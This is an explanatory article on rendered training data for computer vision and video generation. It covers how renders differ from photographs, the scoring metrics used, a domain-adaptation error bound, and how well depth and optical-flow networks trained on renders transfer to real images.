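# Rendered training data: transfer to real images and use in training video generators

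## What is rendered training data, and what does it mean for a model to generalise from it?

Rendered training data is images or video that graphics software computes from a description of a three-dimensional scene, for use in training a machine-learning model. The software may be an animation package such as Blender, a game engine such as Unreal Engine, or a finished game. Rendered data is attractive mainly because whoever builds the scene already has the labels the model should learn to predict, such as which object each pixel belongs to, how far away it is and where the camera stood. With photographs, people have to add labels by hand or estimate them, and neither works well for some quantities. The standard example is optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two frames, which nobody can draw reliably on ordinary footage. Greff, Belletti and colleagues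 (2022) note in *Kubric* that optical flow was the first branch of computer vision to rely on synthetic data for evaluation.

Because renders differ from photographs, a model trained on renders may do well on other renders but fail on camera footage. Researchers first met this problem with recognition models, which output a label or a measurement for an image. It now also arises with video generators, which learn to imitate the clips in their training set and produce new clips from a text prompt.

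### How a renderer makes one training example

Kubric is an open-source framework that connects Blender to a physics simulator, PyBullet. Greff and colleagues print a short script that uses it to make one example. The script adds a floor, a point light and a camera aimed at the centre to an empty scene. It then picks eight objects at random from a library of 3D models, which are meshes of small polygons that describe a shape. Each object gets a random colour and velocity, and the script also randomly chooses whether it is metallic and whether light passes through it. Where objects overlap, the script moves them apart. PyBullet computes how everything falls and collides, and Blender turns the result into frames. A new random seed gives a new scene, so one script can produce as many clips as the available computing power allows.

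The two main ways to render a scene are ray tracing and rasterisation. Ray tracing follows paths of light through the scene, so it reproduces soft shadows, reflections and refraction. Rasterisation projects the polygons onto the image and approximates the lighting, which is how game engines usually reach interactive speeds. Greff and colleagues chose ray tracing for its realism, although it can be several orders of magnitude slower than rasterisation.

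Along with the colour image, the renderer outputs the ground truth, which is the exact values a model should predict. It computes these from the same geometry as the image. Suppose a simple camera has a focal length of 500 pixels, and a point is 5 metres in front of it and 1 metre to the right. The point appears 500 × 1/5 = 100 pixels right of the image centre. If it has moved to 1.1 metres to the right by the next frame, it appears at 110 pixels. The depth at that pixel is 5 metres and the optical flow is 10 pixels to the right, and nobody has to inspect the image to find these values. Kubric exports depth, flow, a mask for every object, the direction each surface faces, the camera's position and orientation (its pose), and a list of collisions.

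Other pipelines vary the method to suit the task. *Beyond Spatio-Temporal Priors* (2026) describes a dataset of 360,000 image pairs in which each scene has two or three objects, the camera adjusts its distance to keep them all in view, and the flow is copied directly from Blender's record of motion. Tang and Jia (2023), in *A New Benchmark*, needed only a class label per image. They take one 3D model, whose class supplies the label, light it from a random point, place the camera somewhere on a sphere around it, give it a random material, and paste the render over a random background image.

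Exact labels still depend on careful engineering. *BEDLAM2.0* (2025), a dataset of rendered people filmed by moving virtual cameras, reports that Unreal Engine stored the wrong camera pose. The engine blends several instants into each frame to imitate motion blur, but it recorded the pose at the last instant instead of the middle one. The error was noticeable when the camera moved fast, so *BEDLAM2.0* used a custom plugin to log the pose at every instant.

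With filmed video, researchers have to estimate the same information from the pixels. In *Hy-Nomas*, Tencent's Hy Visual Generation Team (2026) trained a video model on clips from both real and virtual environments and estimated camera paths with separate software. The estimation took enough computation that they ran it on only a subset of clips, filtering out unsuitable footage beforehand and failed estimates afterward.

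### Rendered data and AI-generated data

Many papers call rendered images "synthetic data", but the phrase is ambiguous. *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data* (2026) observes that people now associate it strongly with AI-generated content, although the practice is decades older than generative AI. Here, AI-generated data means images or video sampled from a trained generative model. Smutny and Jones (2025), in *The Effects of using created Synthetic images in Computer Vision training*, also separate the two, reserving "synthetic" for images made with rendering software and excluding the output of generative networks, which they describe as learned statistical approximations.

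Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026), in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, summarise the trade-off between rendered and AI-generated frames: rendering gives exact annotation but realism limited by the 3D models, while generation gives approximate annotation but learned realism. A rendered frame is made from a scene, so its labels are exact, but it contains only what someone modelled. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) lists the inputs as manually created geometry, materials, lighting and motion. An AI-generated frame has no such scene, so another model has to estimate its depth or object outlines. However, the generator can learn from photographs the textures and sensor noise that nobody would know how to specify by hand.

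Developers of video generators already treat the two differently. Alibaba's Wan Team (2025), in *Wan*, trained a classifier to remove AI-generated images from the training set of their video model, and for the same model they drew hundreds of millions of pictures of Chinese characters on white backgrounds, so that it would learn to write. (Those pictures are flat drawings, without a 3D scene, but a program made them and their text is known exactly.)

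Some cases are borderline. A renderer computes depth, surface direction and material for each pixel before it works out the final colours, and these intermediate images are called G-buffers. In *RGBX-Next* (2026), a generative model produces the final picture from the G-buffers, so the geometry is rendered but the appearance is AI-generated. A screen recording of a game is also borderline. It is rendered data, but it keeps only the final colours, so the labels are lost without access to the engine.

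### Generalising from renders to photographs

In machine learning, a model generalises if it performs well on examples outside its training set. The usual theory assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same process generates both with the same probabilities. For rendered data, that process is the rendering script, which sets the 3D models, materials and range of camera positions. A model can generalise in this sense, scoring highly on new renders from the same script, and still do badly on photographs, which come from a different distribution. More renders improve the estimate of the script's distribution, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they improve results on photographs.

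Tang and Jia test each model on new renders from the training distribution, on renders without a background, and on real images. They use the renders without a background to check whether the model recognises the object or relies on its surroundings.

The sim-to-real gap is how much worse a model performs on real images when it is trained on rendered data instead of real data. Suppose a detector trained on photographs finds 80 per cent of the cars in a set of street photographs, and one trained on renders finds 65 per cent of the cars in the same set. The gap is 15 points. The second detector might find 95 per cent of the cars in new renders, but its 30-point drop on the photographs doesn't measure the gap, because the photographs may be harder for any model. Part of the gap comes from differences in how scenes look (the appearance gap) and part from differences in what they contain (the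 content gap).

A video generator generalises from rendered clips if it learns something from them, such as how an object looks as the camera circles it, and applies it to subjects the renders never included, while its output still looks filmed. This differs slightly from what generalising means for a model that predicts labels.

### Three training set-ups

A statement that a model "was trained on synthetic data" can describe very different experiments.

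In render-only training, the model gets no real images. Sinha and colleagues describe a system that estimates the position and orientation of strawberries for a harvesting robot and was trained only on rendered fruit. Render-only training is the hardest test of rendered data, because the model has no other source of information about what photographs look like.

Mixed training uses both real and rendered images at every stage. Greff and colleagues report a human-pose model whose training batches were an 80/20 mix of real and rendered images. The rendered images added body positions that people seldom photograph, and the real images kept the model trained on ordinary pictures.

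In the remaining set-up, researchers pretrain the network on real images to give it general visual features, then fine-tune it on renders to teach it a narrower task. They also use the reverse order, pretraining on renders and fine-tuning on a small set of labelled photographs, so the network trains on real images last.

Actual experiments can combine these kinds of training. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Video Enhances Physical Fidelity in Video Synthesis*, took a video generator pretrained only on real video and continued training it on a mix of rendered and real clips. Results labelled "synthetic only" may also involve real images. Smutny and Jones use that label for some results, but they describe their networks as transfer-learning models, which usually means networks that start with weights learned on other data. If those weights came from photographs, as is common,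 the networks had already learned from real images before they were trained on renders.

### How a video diffusion model learns

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into video by repeated denoising. In Wan, a typical design, a compression network first reduces each clip to a smaller array of numbers called a latent. An 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels becomes a grid of 21 by 90 by 160 positions with 16 numbers at each. Each training step blends a clip's latent z with random noise ε of the same size, using a randomly chosen mixing level t between 0 and 1, to give xₜ = t·z + (1 − t)·ε. A second network, the denoising network, receives xₜ and t and is trained to predict z − ε, the direction from the noise to the latent. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and z − ε. For example, if one number in the latent is z = 0.8, with ε =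 −0.4 and t = 0.25, the blend is −0.1 and the target is 1.2. Moving from −0.1 at that rate for the remaining 0.75 of the way recovers the original value, since −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and follows the denoising network's predictions in small steps, then the compression network's decoder expands the finished latent into frames.

A text encoder converts the caption into a list of vectors, which the video network uses as an extra input for each prediction, so the same noisy blend can lead to a dog with one caption and a train with another. Developers usually leave the caption out of a fraction of training examples. *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a generator only on program-drawn clips of moving letters, omits it with a probability of one in ten. The network then learns to predict both with and without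 a caption. During generation, the software can exaggerate the difference between the two predictions to make the video follow the prompt more closely, which is called classifier-free guidance. Captions for real clips usually come from another AI model. For rendered clips, Zhao and colleagues assemble captions from descriptions of the scene's parts. With N objects, M settings and C camera moves, they write N + M + C descriptions and combine them to cover N × M × C possible videos.

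### Why realism matters differently for a generator

A recognition model's loss depends only on its answer. If the model labels a rendered car "car", the loss is the same whether or not the paint looks like plastic, so the model can learn to ignore the paint. Unrealistic rendering does harm only if the model comes to rely on something that photographs lack, or fails to learn something they contain.

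A generator has no such freedom, because it is trained to reproduce the clip itself. The prediction that minimises the squared error is the average of z − ε over all the training clips consistent with a given noisy blend and caption. A network that learned this perfectly would produce videos with the same statistics as its training set, including any plastic-looking paint and overly clean shadows. The loss has no separate term for geometry or motion, so a generator can learn from a render's consistent perspective only through the same objective that rewards copying the render's look.

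This is why some developers keep rendered footage out of their training data. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes video models from the chip company NVIDIA, uses a classifier to discard game footage and animation on the grounds that they could lead to poor quality or unrealistic dynamics. Zhao and colleagues instead add words such as "rendered" to the captions of their rendered clips, hoping that the network will associate the rendered look with those words and leave it out when a prompt does not ask for it.

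### How researchers score the results

Work on recognition mostly uses two scores. The first, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is used for models that label every pixel. For each class, the number of pixels that both the model and the ground truth assign to it is divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose an image has 95 pixels of road and 5 of pedestrian, and a model labels them all road. It gets 95 per cent of the pixels right, but its mIoU is only 0.475, the average of 95/100 for road and 0/5 for pedestrian.

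AP50 is a measure of object detection accuracy. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with a real object's box is at least 0.5. The evaluator ranks the predictions by the model's confidence, then averages precision (the share of predictions so far that are correct) over the range of recall (the share of real objects found). If an image contains two cars and the model predicts three boxes, of which the most and least confident are correct, precision is 1 when the model has found the first car and 2/3 when it has found the second, so AP50 is (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. With several classes, researchers average AP50 across them and often write the result as mAP@50.

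Generated video has no single correct answer to compare with, so Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*, proposed comparing whole collections. Their Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) passes real and generated clips through I3D, a network trained to recognise human actions in YouTube videos, and records its internal responses. It summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those responses and computes

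‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With a single response the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real clips average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and generated clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 3, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13. Lower is better. Even two samples of the same real footage give a value above zero, and the value depends on the number of clips, so Unterthiner and colleagues insist on equal sample sizes in any comparison.

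FVD has weaknesses that matter for rendered data in particular. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (Ge et al., 2024) showed that it gives more weight to the content of individual frames than to motion, and better motion is one possible benefit of rendered video. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) points out that the single number also doesn't show where two collections differ, so a rendered look and a narrow choice of subjects could raise it in the same way. Zheng and colleagues avoided FVD for their moving letters because I3D's features come from natural video and transfer poorly to such clips. They compared colour, size, direction and speed with the known values instead.

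Human judgement remains the gold standard for evaluating generated video because automatic scores correlate only weakly with it, according to *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026). But human ratings depend on the instructions raters receive. Zhao and colleagues asked raters to focus on physical fidelity, such as whether limbs stay intact, and left aesthetics out of the criteria, so a high success rate on their test is weak evidence that the clips look photographic.

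## How do rendered images differ from photographs?

When a camera takes a photograph, light passes through a lens and strikes a sensor, and the camera's software processes the sensor's output. A plain render leaves out these steps and shows the light that would reach an idealised camera in a scene someone built from the 3D models they had. The missing camera effects and the simplified surfaces and lighting make up the appearance gap. The content gap comes from the choice of objects, their arrangement and their movement.

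### Lens, sensor and camera software

A glass lens bends each wavelength of light by a slightly different amount, so the red, green and blue parts of a picture don't quite line up. This chromatic aberration leaves thin coloured fringes where dark areas meet light ones. Lenses also blur anything out of focus, and wide-angle lenses curve straight lines. Software can straighten the lines, but this stretches and blurs the outer part of the picture. In a plain render, straight lines stay straight and even distant edges are sharp.

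Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow Estimation?*, tested whether this matters for stereo vision, in which a network estimates depth by matching points between a left and a right image. They trained one network on clean renders and another on the same renders with the blur and strong colours of a particular stereo camera added. On pictures from that camera, the second network recovered much finer detail, especially near the borders, where the lens blur was worst. The clean renders had crisp outlines everywhere, so the first network never had a chance to learn that the outline of an object can be blurry. (Mayer and colleagues judged this test by eye.)

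The sensor also adds noise and colour errors. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should collect 100 of them is typically off by about 10, or 10 per cent, while one that should collect 10,000 is off by about 100, or 1 per cent. Dark areas therefore look grainier, and the electronics add noise that doesn't depend on brightness. Most colour sensors record only one colour per pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters called a Bayer pattern. The camera fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels, which can cause false colours along edges. When Mayer and colleagues imitated this process in their renders, the network's score on KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car in Germany, improved by 5 per cent. The real benefit may be larger, because most of the changes were along object outlines, where KITTI has gaps in its ground truth.

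Very bright areas exceed what the sensor can record and turn plain white, and the camera's software then adjusts colour and contrast. Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (*Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, 2018) added chromatic aberration, blur, exposure changes, noise and colour shifts to renders one at a time, then trained car detectors on the original and altered images together. A detector trained on 2,975 unaltered images from Virtual KITTI, a rendered imitation of KITTI, had an AP50 of 54.6 out of 100 on real KITTI images. Every effect raised that score, by between 2.8 points for exposure and 6.5 for chromatic aberration. With unaltered images from the game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), the score was 46.8, and the effects raised it by 1.1 to 2.3 points.

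For Virtual KITTI, the gains from applying the five effects separately add up to 22 points, but applying all five together gained only 7.3. Some of each gain probably comes from making the training images more varied, regardless of which effect is used. Random rotation, scaling and cropping also add variety, but they lowered the score of the full Virtual KITTI set by 3.1 points.

Photographs also differ from one another in camera style. In *Sensor Transfer* (Carlson, Skinner and colleagues, 2018), a network learned which camera effects would make GTA V frames resemble two real datasets. For Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from German cities, it mainly darkened the frames. For KITTI, it made them brighter and bluer. For both, it reduced the blur setting almost to zero, which suggests that the simple blur formula in these experiments matches real lenses poorly.

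### Materials and light

Graphics software usually describes a surface by a few quantities, such as base colour and shininess, and wraps a flat image around it for texture. Real surfaces have dust, scratches and wear, and some, like skin, scatter light beneath the surface. Simplified materials tend to look too uniform and have highlights that are too regular. In *Enhancing Photorealism Enhancement*, Richter, Abu AlHaija and Koltun (2021) trained a network to make GTA V frames look like Cityscapes, and its changes give some idea of what the game lacked. It added gloss to cars, smoothed the asphalt and turned dry hills green. The gloss concerns materials, but the green hills have more to do with the German climate in the Cityscapes photographs, so the changes reflect differences in location as well as rendering.

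Lighting takes a lot of computation because light reaches a surface both directly and after bouncing off other surfaces. Renderers that include the bounces, which is called global illumination, estimate the light at each pixel by averaging random light paths. Too few paths leave a grain that differs from sensor noise. Faster methods leave out most of the bounces, so shadows come out too hard or too dark and surfaces don't pick up colour from their neighbours.

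Schlachter, DeFanti and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data*, measured how much this matters by rendering copies of real photographs. They used NORB, an existing set of photographs of toys, each painted a single matte colour. They scanned 25 of the toys in 3D and, for each of 4,050 photographs, rendered the same toy from the same angle. They then trained the same small classifier on each version and tested it on photographs, where random guessing would score 20 per cent.

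| Training images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Flat colour, no shading | 53.3% |
| Smooth shading, no shadows | 53.1% |
| Smooth shading with approximate shadows | 60.9% |
| Direct light with hard shadows | 66.5% |
| Global illumination, 1 sample per pixel | 64.4% |
| Global illumination, 4 samples per pixel | 73.1% |
| Global illumination, 128 samples per pixel | 74.7% |
| Photographs | 95.0% |

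The classifier learned no more from images with shading alone than from silhouettes, but adding shadows and bounced light raised its score by more than 20 points. Going from 4 to 128 samples took about 32 times the computation and added only 1.6 points. The best render still scored 20 points below the photographs, although the toys and viewpoints were the same and the paint was a very simple material. Possible causes include errors in the scans, lights that didn't quite match the original set-up, and the camera effects described above, but the experiment doesn't separate them.

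Images that look more realistic to people aren't always better for training. Schlachter and colleagues also altered the renders with generative networks. The best single network raised accuracy to 77.7 per cent, though some of the most useful images had exaggerated edges, shadows and reflections.

Accurate lighting matters less for some tasks. Mayer and colleagues trained optical-flow networks on flying chairs under three kinds of lighting and tested them on Sintel, a rendered film. The average error was 4.41 pixels with no lighting effects, 4.16 with fixed shading and 4.22 with ray-traced light and shadows. A network mainly needs visible surface detail to follow a point between frames. Mayer and colleagues concluded that realism is overrated for this task, but warned that the finding may not hold for recognising objects. The toy experiment suggests that it doesn't.

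### Objects, layouts and motion

Rendered objects are often too clean, with flat walls and perfect corners, because somebody has to model every dent, weed and piece of litter. They also repeat. ISETAuto, a set of rendered driving scenes in *Neural Network Generalization* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2019), has about 30,000 cars but fewer than 100 car models, so each model appears some 300 times on average. A network could memorise those models without learning what cars in general look like. Textures can be repetitive too. In another experiment by Mayer and colleagues, networks trained on moving shapes had an error of 4.57 pixels on Sintel when the shapes were covered with varied photographs, compared with 5.08 and 5.85 when they were covered with two kinds of computer-generated pattern.

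Layouts differ even when two datasets contain the same kinds of object in similar amounts. Richter and colleagues mapped how often each kind of object appears at each position in the image. They found that GTA V usually has sky at the top, where Cityscapes is more likely to have trees, and that many Cityscapes images show a star logo at the bottom, on the bonnet of the car carrying the camera. Earlier methods for making GTA V look like Cityscapes copied these layout patterns, painting trees into the sky and star logos onto the road. The weather differs too. According to *REGEN* (2025), a widely used set of GTA V images covers many weather conditions and times of day, while the Cityscapes photographs were all taken in good weather.

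For training, a crude scene with the right layout can be more useful than a realistic one with the wrong layout. Mayer and colleagues built a rendered set called Driving, which uses blocks and cylinders for buildings and has no pedestrians or road signs. Its layout resembles KITTI's, with a flat road at the bottom and a forward-moving camera. A network trained on Driving had an optical-flow error of 11.1 pixels on KITTI, against 16.2 to 18.3 for networks trained on four other rendered sets. It did worst of all on Sintel, which has no such layout. Similarly, in car-detection tests by Carlson and colleagues, a detector trained on the full Virtual KITTI set scored 58.3 on KITTI, against 49.8 for one trained on an equally large GTA V set, although GTA V is more photorealistic.

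Motion has its own statistics, such as how fast things move and in which directions. Mayer and colleagues started with a training set whose speeds matched Sintel's. When they tripled the size of the movements, the error on Sintel rose from 4.60 to 5.75 pixels. Adding shapes that grow and shrink, as objects do when a camera drives towards or away from them, cut the error on KITTI from 18.1 to 15.5.

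Animated motion can also be physically wrong. Butler, Wulff and colleagues (2012) turned the animated film *Sintel* into a benchmark in *A Naturalistic Open Source Movie for Optical Flow Evaluation*. They note that objects in the film sometimes pass through each other and that the main character's head has its own lighting. They advise caution in using the film to train algorithms that depend on real-world physics.

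### Measured statistics

Photographs of very different subjects share some statistical regularities. One involves spatial frequency, or how rapidly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while a lawn has many high ones. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) explains that the power in natural images falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency f leaves about a quarter of the power. A 1/f² fall is a straight line with a slope of −2 on a graph with logarithmic axes. The power in natural images is also concentrated in horizontal and vertical directions.

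Butler and colleagues compared Sintel with clips of similar scenes from feature films, television and amateur video. The horizontal slope of the power spectrum was −2.27 for Sintel and −2.36 for the real clips. They also measured differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, which are mostly tiny but can be very large at edges. Kurtosis, which measures how common such extremes are, was 58.6 for Sintel, 49.9 for the real clips and 23.9 for Middlebury, an older benchmark that includes real footage (a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3). By these measures, a good render can be closer to ordinary film than some camera footage. However, Sintel is a finished film with defocus, motion blur and colour correction, so plain renders may not match as well.

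Colour is easier to get wrong. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) found that its program-generated images were too saturated and lacked very dark and very bright areas, and that networks trained on image sets with more natural colours performed better. Those images were abstract patterns without a 3D scene, so this is only indirect evidence about renders.

Renders that match these averages can still be distinguished from photographs. *Distinguishing Computer-generated Graphics from Natural Images Based on Sensor Pattern Noise* (2018) reports that an earlier classifier told the two apart with 93.2 per cent accuracy. The paper's own method uses the noise pattern from camera sensors as a clue.

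Like FVD, the widely used Kernel Inception Distance (KID) mixes appearance with content. Richter and colleagues point out that it compares the responses of an object-recognition network, so it depends largely on what the images show. Their alternative cuts both collections into small patches, pairs patches with similar contents, such as road with road, and compares their visual features. Recolouring the GTA V frames to resemble Cityscapes, which leaves every object in place, cut this patch distance by more than half at several levels of detail, in one case from 917 to 210. The KID fell only from 41.4 to 41.3. Colour therefore accounted for much of the measured appearance gap.

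Training experiments can also separate the two gaps. In *CARLA2Real* (2024), a learned model made frames from the driving simulator CARLA look more photographic while keeping the same scenes and labels. On Cityscapes, a network trained on the restyled frames achieved nearly twice the intersection over union of one trained on the originals. Most of that gain probably comes from appearance, although restyling can also add content, such as the trees in the sky.

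### Why small differences matter

A network can come to rely on any cue that holds throughout its renders, even one that people would hardly notice, because nothing in its training penalises it for doing so. Liu and colleagues simulated a monochrome sensor that recorded the same driving scenes with either 256 brightness levels (8 bits) or 1,024 (10 bits). Car detectors trained on either version had an AP50 of 0.79 on new images of the same bit depth. The detector trained on 8-bit images scored 0.62 on 10-bit images, and the one trained on 10-bit images scored 0.72 on 8-bit images. Detectors trained with different contrast curves did about equally well when tested on their own curve, but poorly on curves that were noticeably different. However, switching between monochrome and two kinds of colour filter at 10 bits made almost no difference.

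### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when its training and test images come from different distributions. It applies to yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a car. Let H be the set of models that the training method can choose from, and h one model in it. Write ε_R(h) for the probability that h is wrong on a render and ε_P(h) for the probability that it is wrong on a photograph. Then

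ε_P(h) ≤ ε_R(h) + ½d + λ.

The divergence d compares how often two models in H disagree on renders with how often they disagree on photographs. It is twice the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs of models in H, so it lies between 0 and 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, ε_R + ε_P, that any single model in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the best shared model. On photographs, the error rate of h is at most the error rate of h\* plus the rate at which h and h\* disagree. By the definition of d, their disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on photographs than on renders. On renders, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_R(h) + ε_R(h\*). Adding these up gives the bound, because the error rates of h\* on photographs and renders sum to λ.

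Researchers can estimate d without any labels by training a classifier to separate renders from photographs. If there are equal numbers of each and the classifier is wrong on a fraction e of the images, the estimate is d = 2(1 − 2e). This ranges from 0, when the classifier is only guessing (e = 0.5), to 2, when it makes no mistakes. The classifier with 93.2 per cent accuracy has e = 0.068, so d is about 1.73. If a car recogniser is wrong on 2 per cent of renders and λ is 0.05, the bound is 0.02 + 0.86 + 0.05 = 0.93, which guarantees only that the recogniser is wrong on at most 93 per cent of photographs. If better rendering reduced the classifier's accuracy to 55 per cent, d would fall to 0.2 and the bound to 0.17.

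This calculation leaves out a term for the uncertainty in estimating d from a limited sample. With m images of each kind, Ben-David and colleagues add 4√((2v·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m), and the bound then holds with probability 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of images that its models can label in every possible way. Even with a modest v of 1,000, 100,000 images of each kind and δ = 0.05, the term is about 2, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. For large networks, then, the bound is mostly an aid to thinking about the problem and gives no useful numerical guarantee.

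A model can still work on photographs when d is large, because the separating classifier may be using sensor noise that a car recogniser ignores. But when λ is large, any model must do badly on renders or photographs, because its error rates on the two add up to at least λ by definition. If λ is 0.3, a model that is wrong on 2 per cent of renders must be wrong on at least 28 per cent of photographs. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) makes the same point. Measuring λ requires labelled photographs, which people who train on renders usually lack.

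The estimate of d also depends on the kind of classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which two kinds of classifier produce different divergences for the same data. The bound doesn't show whether the divergence comes from appearance or content, and in this form it doesn't cover tasks such as optical flow or video generation.

### Real datasets as a baseline

A model trained on one set of photographs may also do badly on another. Liu and colleagues measured this alongside transfer from renders. They made a rendered set, ISETAuto, by using a traffic simulator to place the vehicles, tracing rays of light through the scene and a model of a real wide-angle lens, and simulating how an automotive sensor would turn that light into pixel values. They compared it with two other rendered sets, SYNTHIA, which is rasterised, and Synscapes, which is ray-traced. The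 real sets were KITTI, Cityscapes and Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD), whose images come from many different cameras. They trained a car detector from scratch on 3,000 images from each set. The table gives each detector's AP50 on real images it had not seen.

| Training set | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| BDD (real) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
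| Cityscapes (real) | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| ISETAuto (rendered) | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Synscapes (rendered) | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| SYNTHIA (rendered) | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

On KITTI, the detector trained on ISETAuto renders scored 0.28 below the one trained on KITTI itself, but only 0.03 to 0.06 below those trained on other real datasets. The sim-to-real gap therefore depends heavily on which real training set the renders are compared with. Renders are a poor substitute for labeled photographs of the exact streets where a system will operate, but renders as good as ISETAuto's may work almost as well as a public dataset from another camera.

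The other two rendered sets transferred poorly. Synscapes is also ray-traced, so ray tracing alone doesn't explain ISETAuto's results. The number of cars doesn't explain them either, since all three rendered sets had around 30,000 or more. ISETAuto's detailed camera simulation is a plausible reason, but its scenes also differed from those in the other sets. The results cover only cars. Liu and colleagues left out pedestrians because their human models were less convincing.

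Carlson and colleagues found a larger difference between real and rendered sets, using 2,975 training images in each case. When tested on KITTI, a detector scored 79.1 if trained on KITTI, 62.7 if trained on Cityscapes, 54.6 if trained on Virtual KITTI and 46.8 if trained on GTA V. Replacing KITTI with Cityscapes, another real dataset, lowered the score by 16 points, about two-thirds of the 25-point drop with Virtual KITTI.

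Transfer between real datasets is also lopsided. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the BDD detector scored 0.67 on KITTI, but the KITTI detector scored only 0.25 on BDD. They suggest that BDD's variety of cameras helps, and that KITTI's labels, which omit small cars, hurt detectors trained on it. The bound from Ben-David and colleagues can't explain this difference, because d and λ are the same in both directions. Only the error on the training distribution differs, and the KITTI detector did better on KITTI images than the BDD detector did on BDD images.

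## How well do networks trained only on renders do on real images?

Performance on real images depends on the task. Networks that learn stereo depth from renders now come close to networks trained on real depth measurements, and sometimes beat them, but networks that learn to name objects from renders alone do badly on photographs. Many of these networks started with weights learned from photographs.

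### Motion and depth

Optical flow was an early success. In *FlowNet* (2015), Dosovitskiy, Fischer and colleagues trained a network to estimate flow directly from two frames. Real street scenes with flow labels numbered only in the hundreds, so they made Flying Chairs, about 22,000 pairs of images in which rendered chairs slide across photographs. They trained from scratch on these odd pictures, and the network was still competitive with other methods of the time on KITTI. (The photographs in the background did give it some real texture to learn from.)

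Karaev and colleagues (2024), in *CoTracker3*, note that most leading point trackers, which follow chosen points through a video, still learn from synthetic clips because real video is hard to annotate. They improved on this by training on real videos labeled by existing trackers.

The best recent evidence comes from stereo matching. A stereo network estimates disparity, a point's sideways shift between the left and right images. Depth equals focal length times the distance between the cameras, divided by disparity. With a focal length of 500 pixels and cameras 0.1 metres apart, a point 5 metres away has a disparity of 10 pixels. An error of one pixel would change the estimated depth to about 4.5 or 5.6 metres. Benchmarks usually report the percentage of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than a threshold.

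In *FoundationStereo*, Wen, Trepte and colleagues (2025) rendered a million stereo pairs with random lighting, objects and camera settings. Some random scenes are impossible to match, such as a wall with a repeating pattern. To remove them, the team trained a first version of the network and replaced every pair on which its matches were off by more than 2 pixels across more than 60 per cent of the image. They did this twice. Adding the new set to existing training data cut the error on Middlebury, a set of real indoor scenes, from 2.34 to 1.15 per cent.

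They also tested the network on ETH3D, a benchmark of greyscale photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. The test was zero-shot, meaning the network had not been trained on any ETH3D images. The table compares it with networks that had. Selective-IGEV is an earlier stereo network.

| Network | Trained on ETH3D images? | Off by more than 0.5 pixels | Off by more than 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective-IGEV | Yes | 3.06% | 1.23% |
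| FoundationStereo | No | 2.31% | 1.52% |
| FoundationStereo, fine-tuned | Yes | 1.26% | 0.26% |

Without being trained on any ETH3D images, FoundationStereo was about as good as the earlier network that was trained on them. But fine-tuning it on ETH3D removed more than four-fifths of its errors above one pixel.

*WAFT-Stereo* (2026) appears to have closed most of the gap with fine-tuned networks. Its stereo training used 7.7 million synthetic pairs and no real ones, and it ranked first on ETH3D for the share of pixels with errors above half a pixel. Its error rate was 61 per cent lower than zero-shot FoundationStereo's at the half-pixel threshold and 81 per cent lower at one pixel. The resulting rates, roughly 0.9 and 0.3 per cent of pixels, are better than the fine-tuned FoundationStereo's at half a pixel and about equal at one pixel.

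Both networks also drew on photographs, however, because they use Depth Anything V2, a network that estimates depth from a single image and was trained on millions of photographs. FoundationStereo's training mix also included InStereo2K, a set of about 2,000 real stereo pairs. Depth Anything V2 seems to have been useful but not essential. When Wen and colleagues removed it together with two other new components in a smaller experiment, the error on Middlebury rose from 1.97 to 2.48 per cent.

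Older networks trained from scratch show a much larger gap. *Neural Markov Random Field for Stereo Matching* (2024) reports that RAFT-Stereo, trained only on the rendered set Scene Flow, got 5.5 per cent of pixels wrong on KITTI's 2015 street scenes. It also lists an error of 1.82 per cent for RAFT-Stereo in the official KITTI ranking, where networks normally train on KITTI images. The two figures come from different KITTI images, but that probably doesn't explain a threefold difference. FoundationStereo's zero-shot error on the 2015 scenes was 2.8 per cent.

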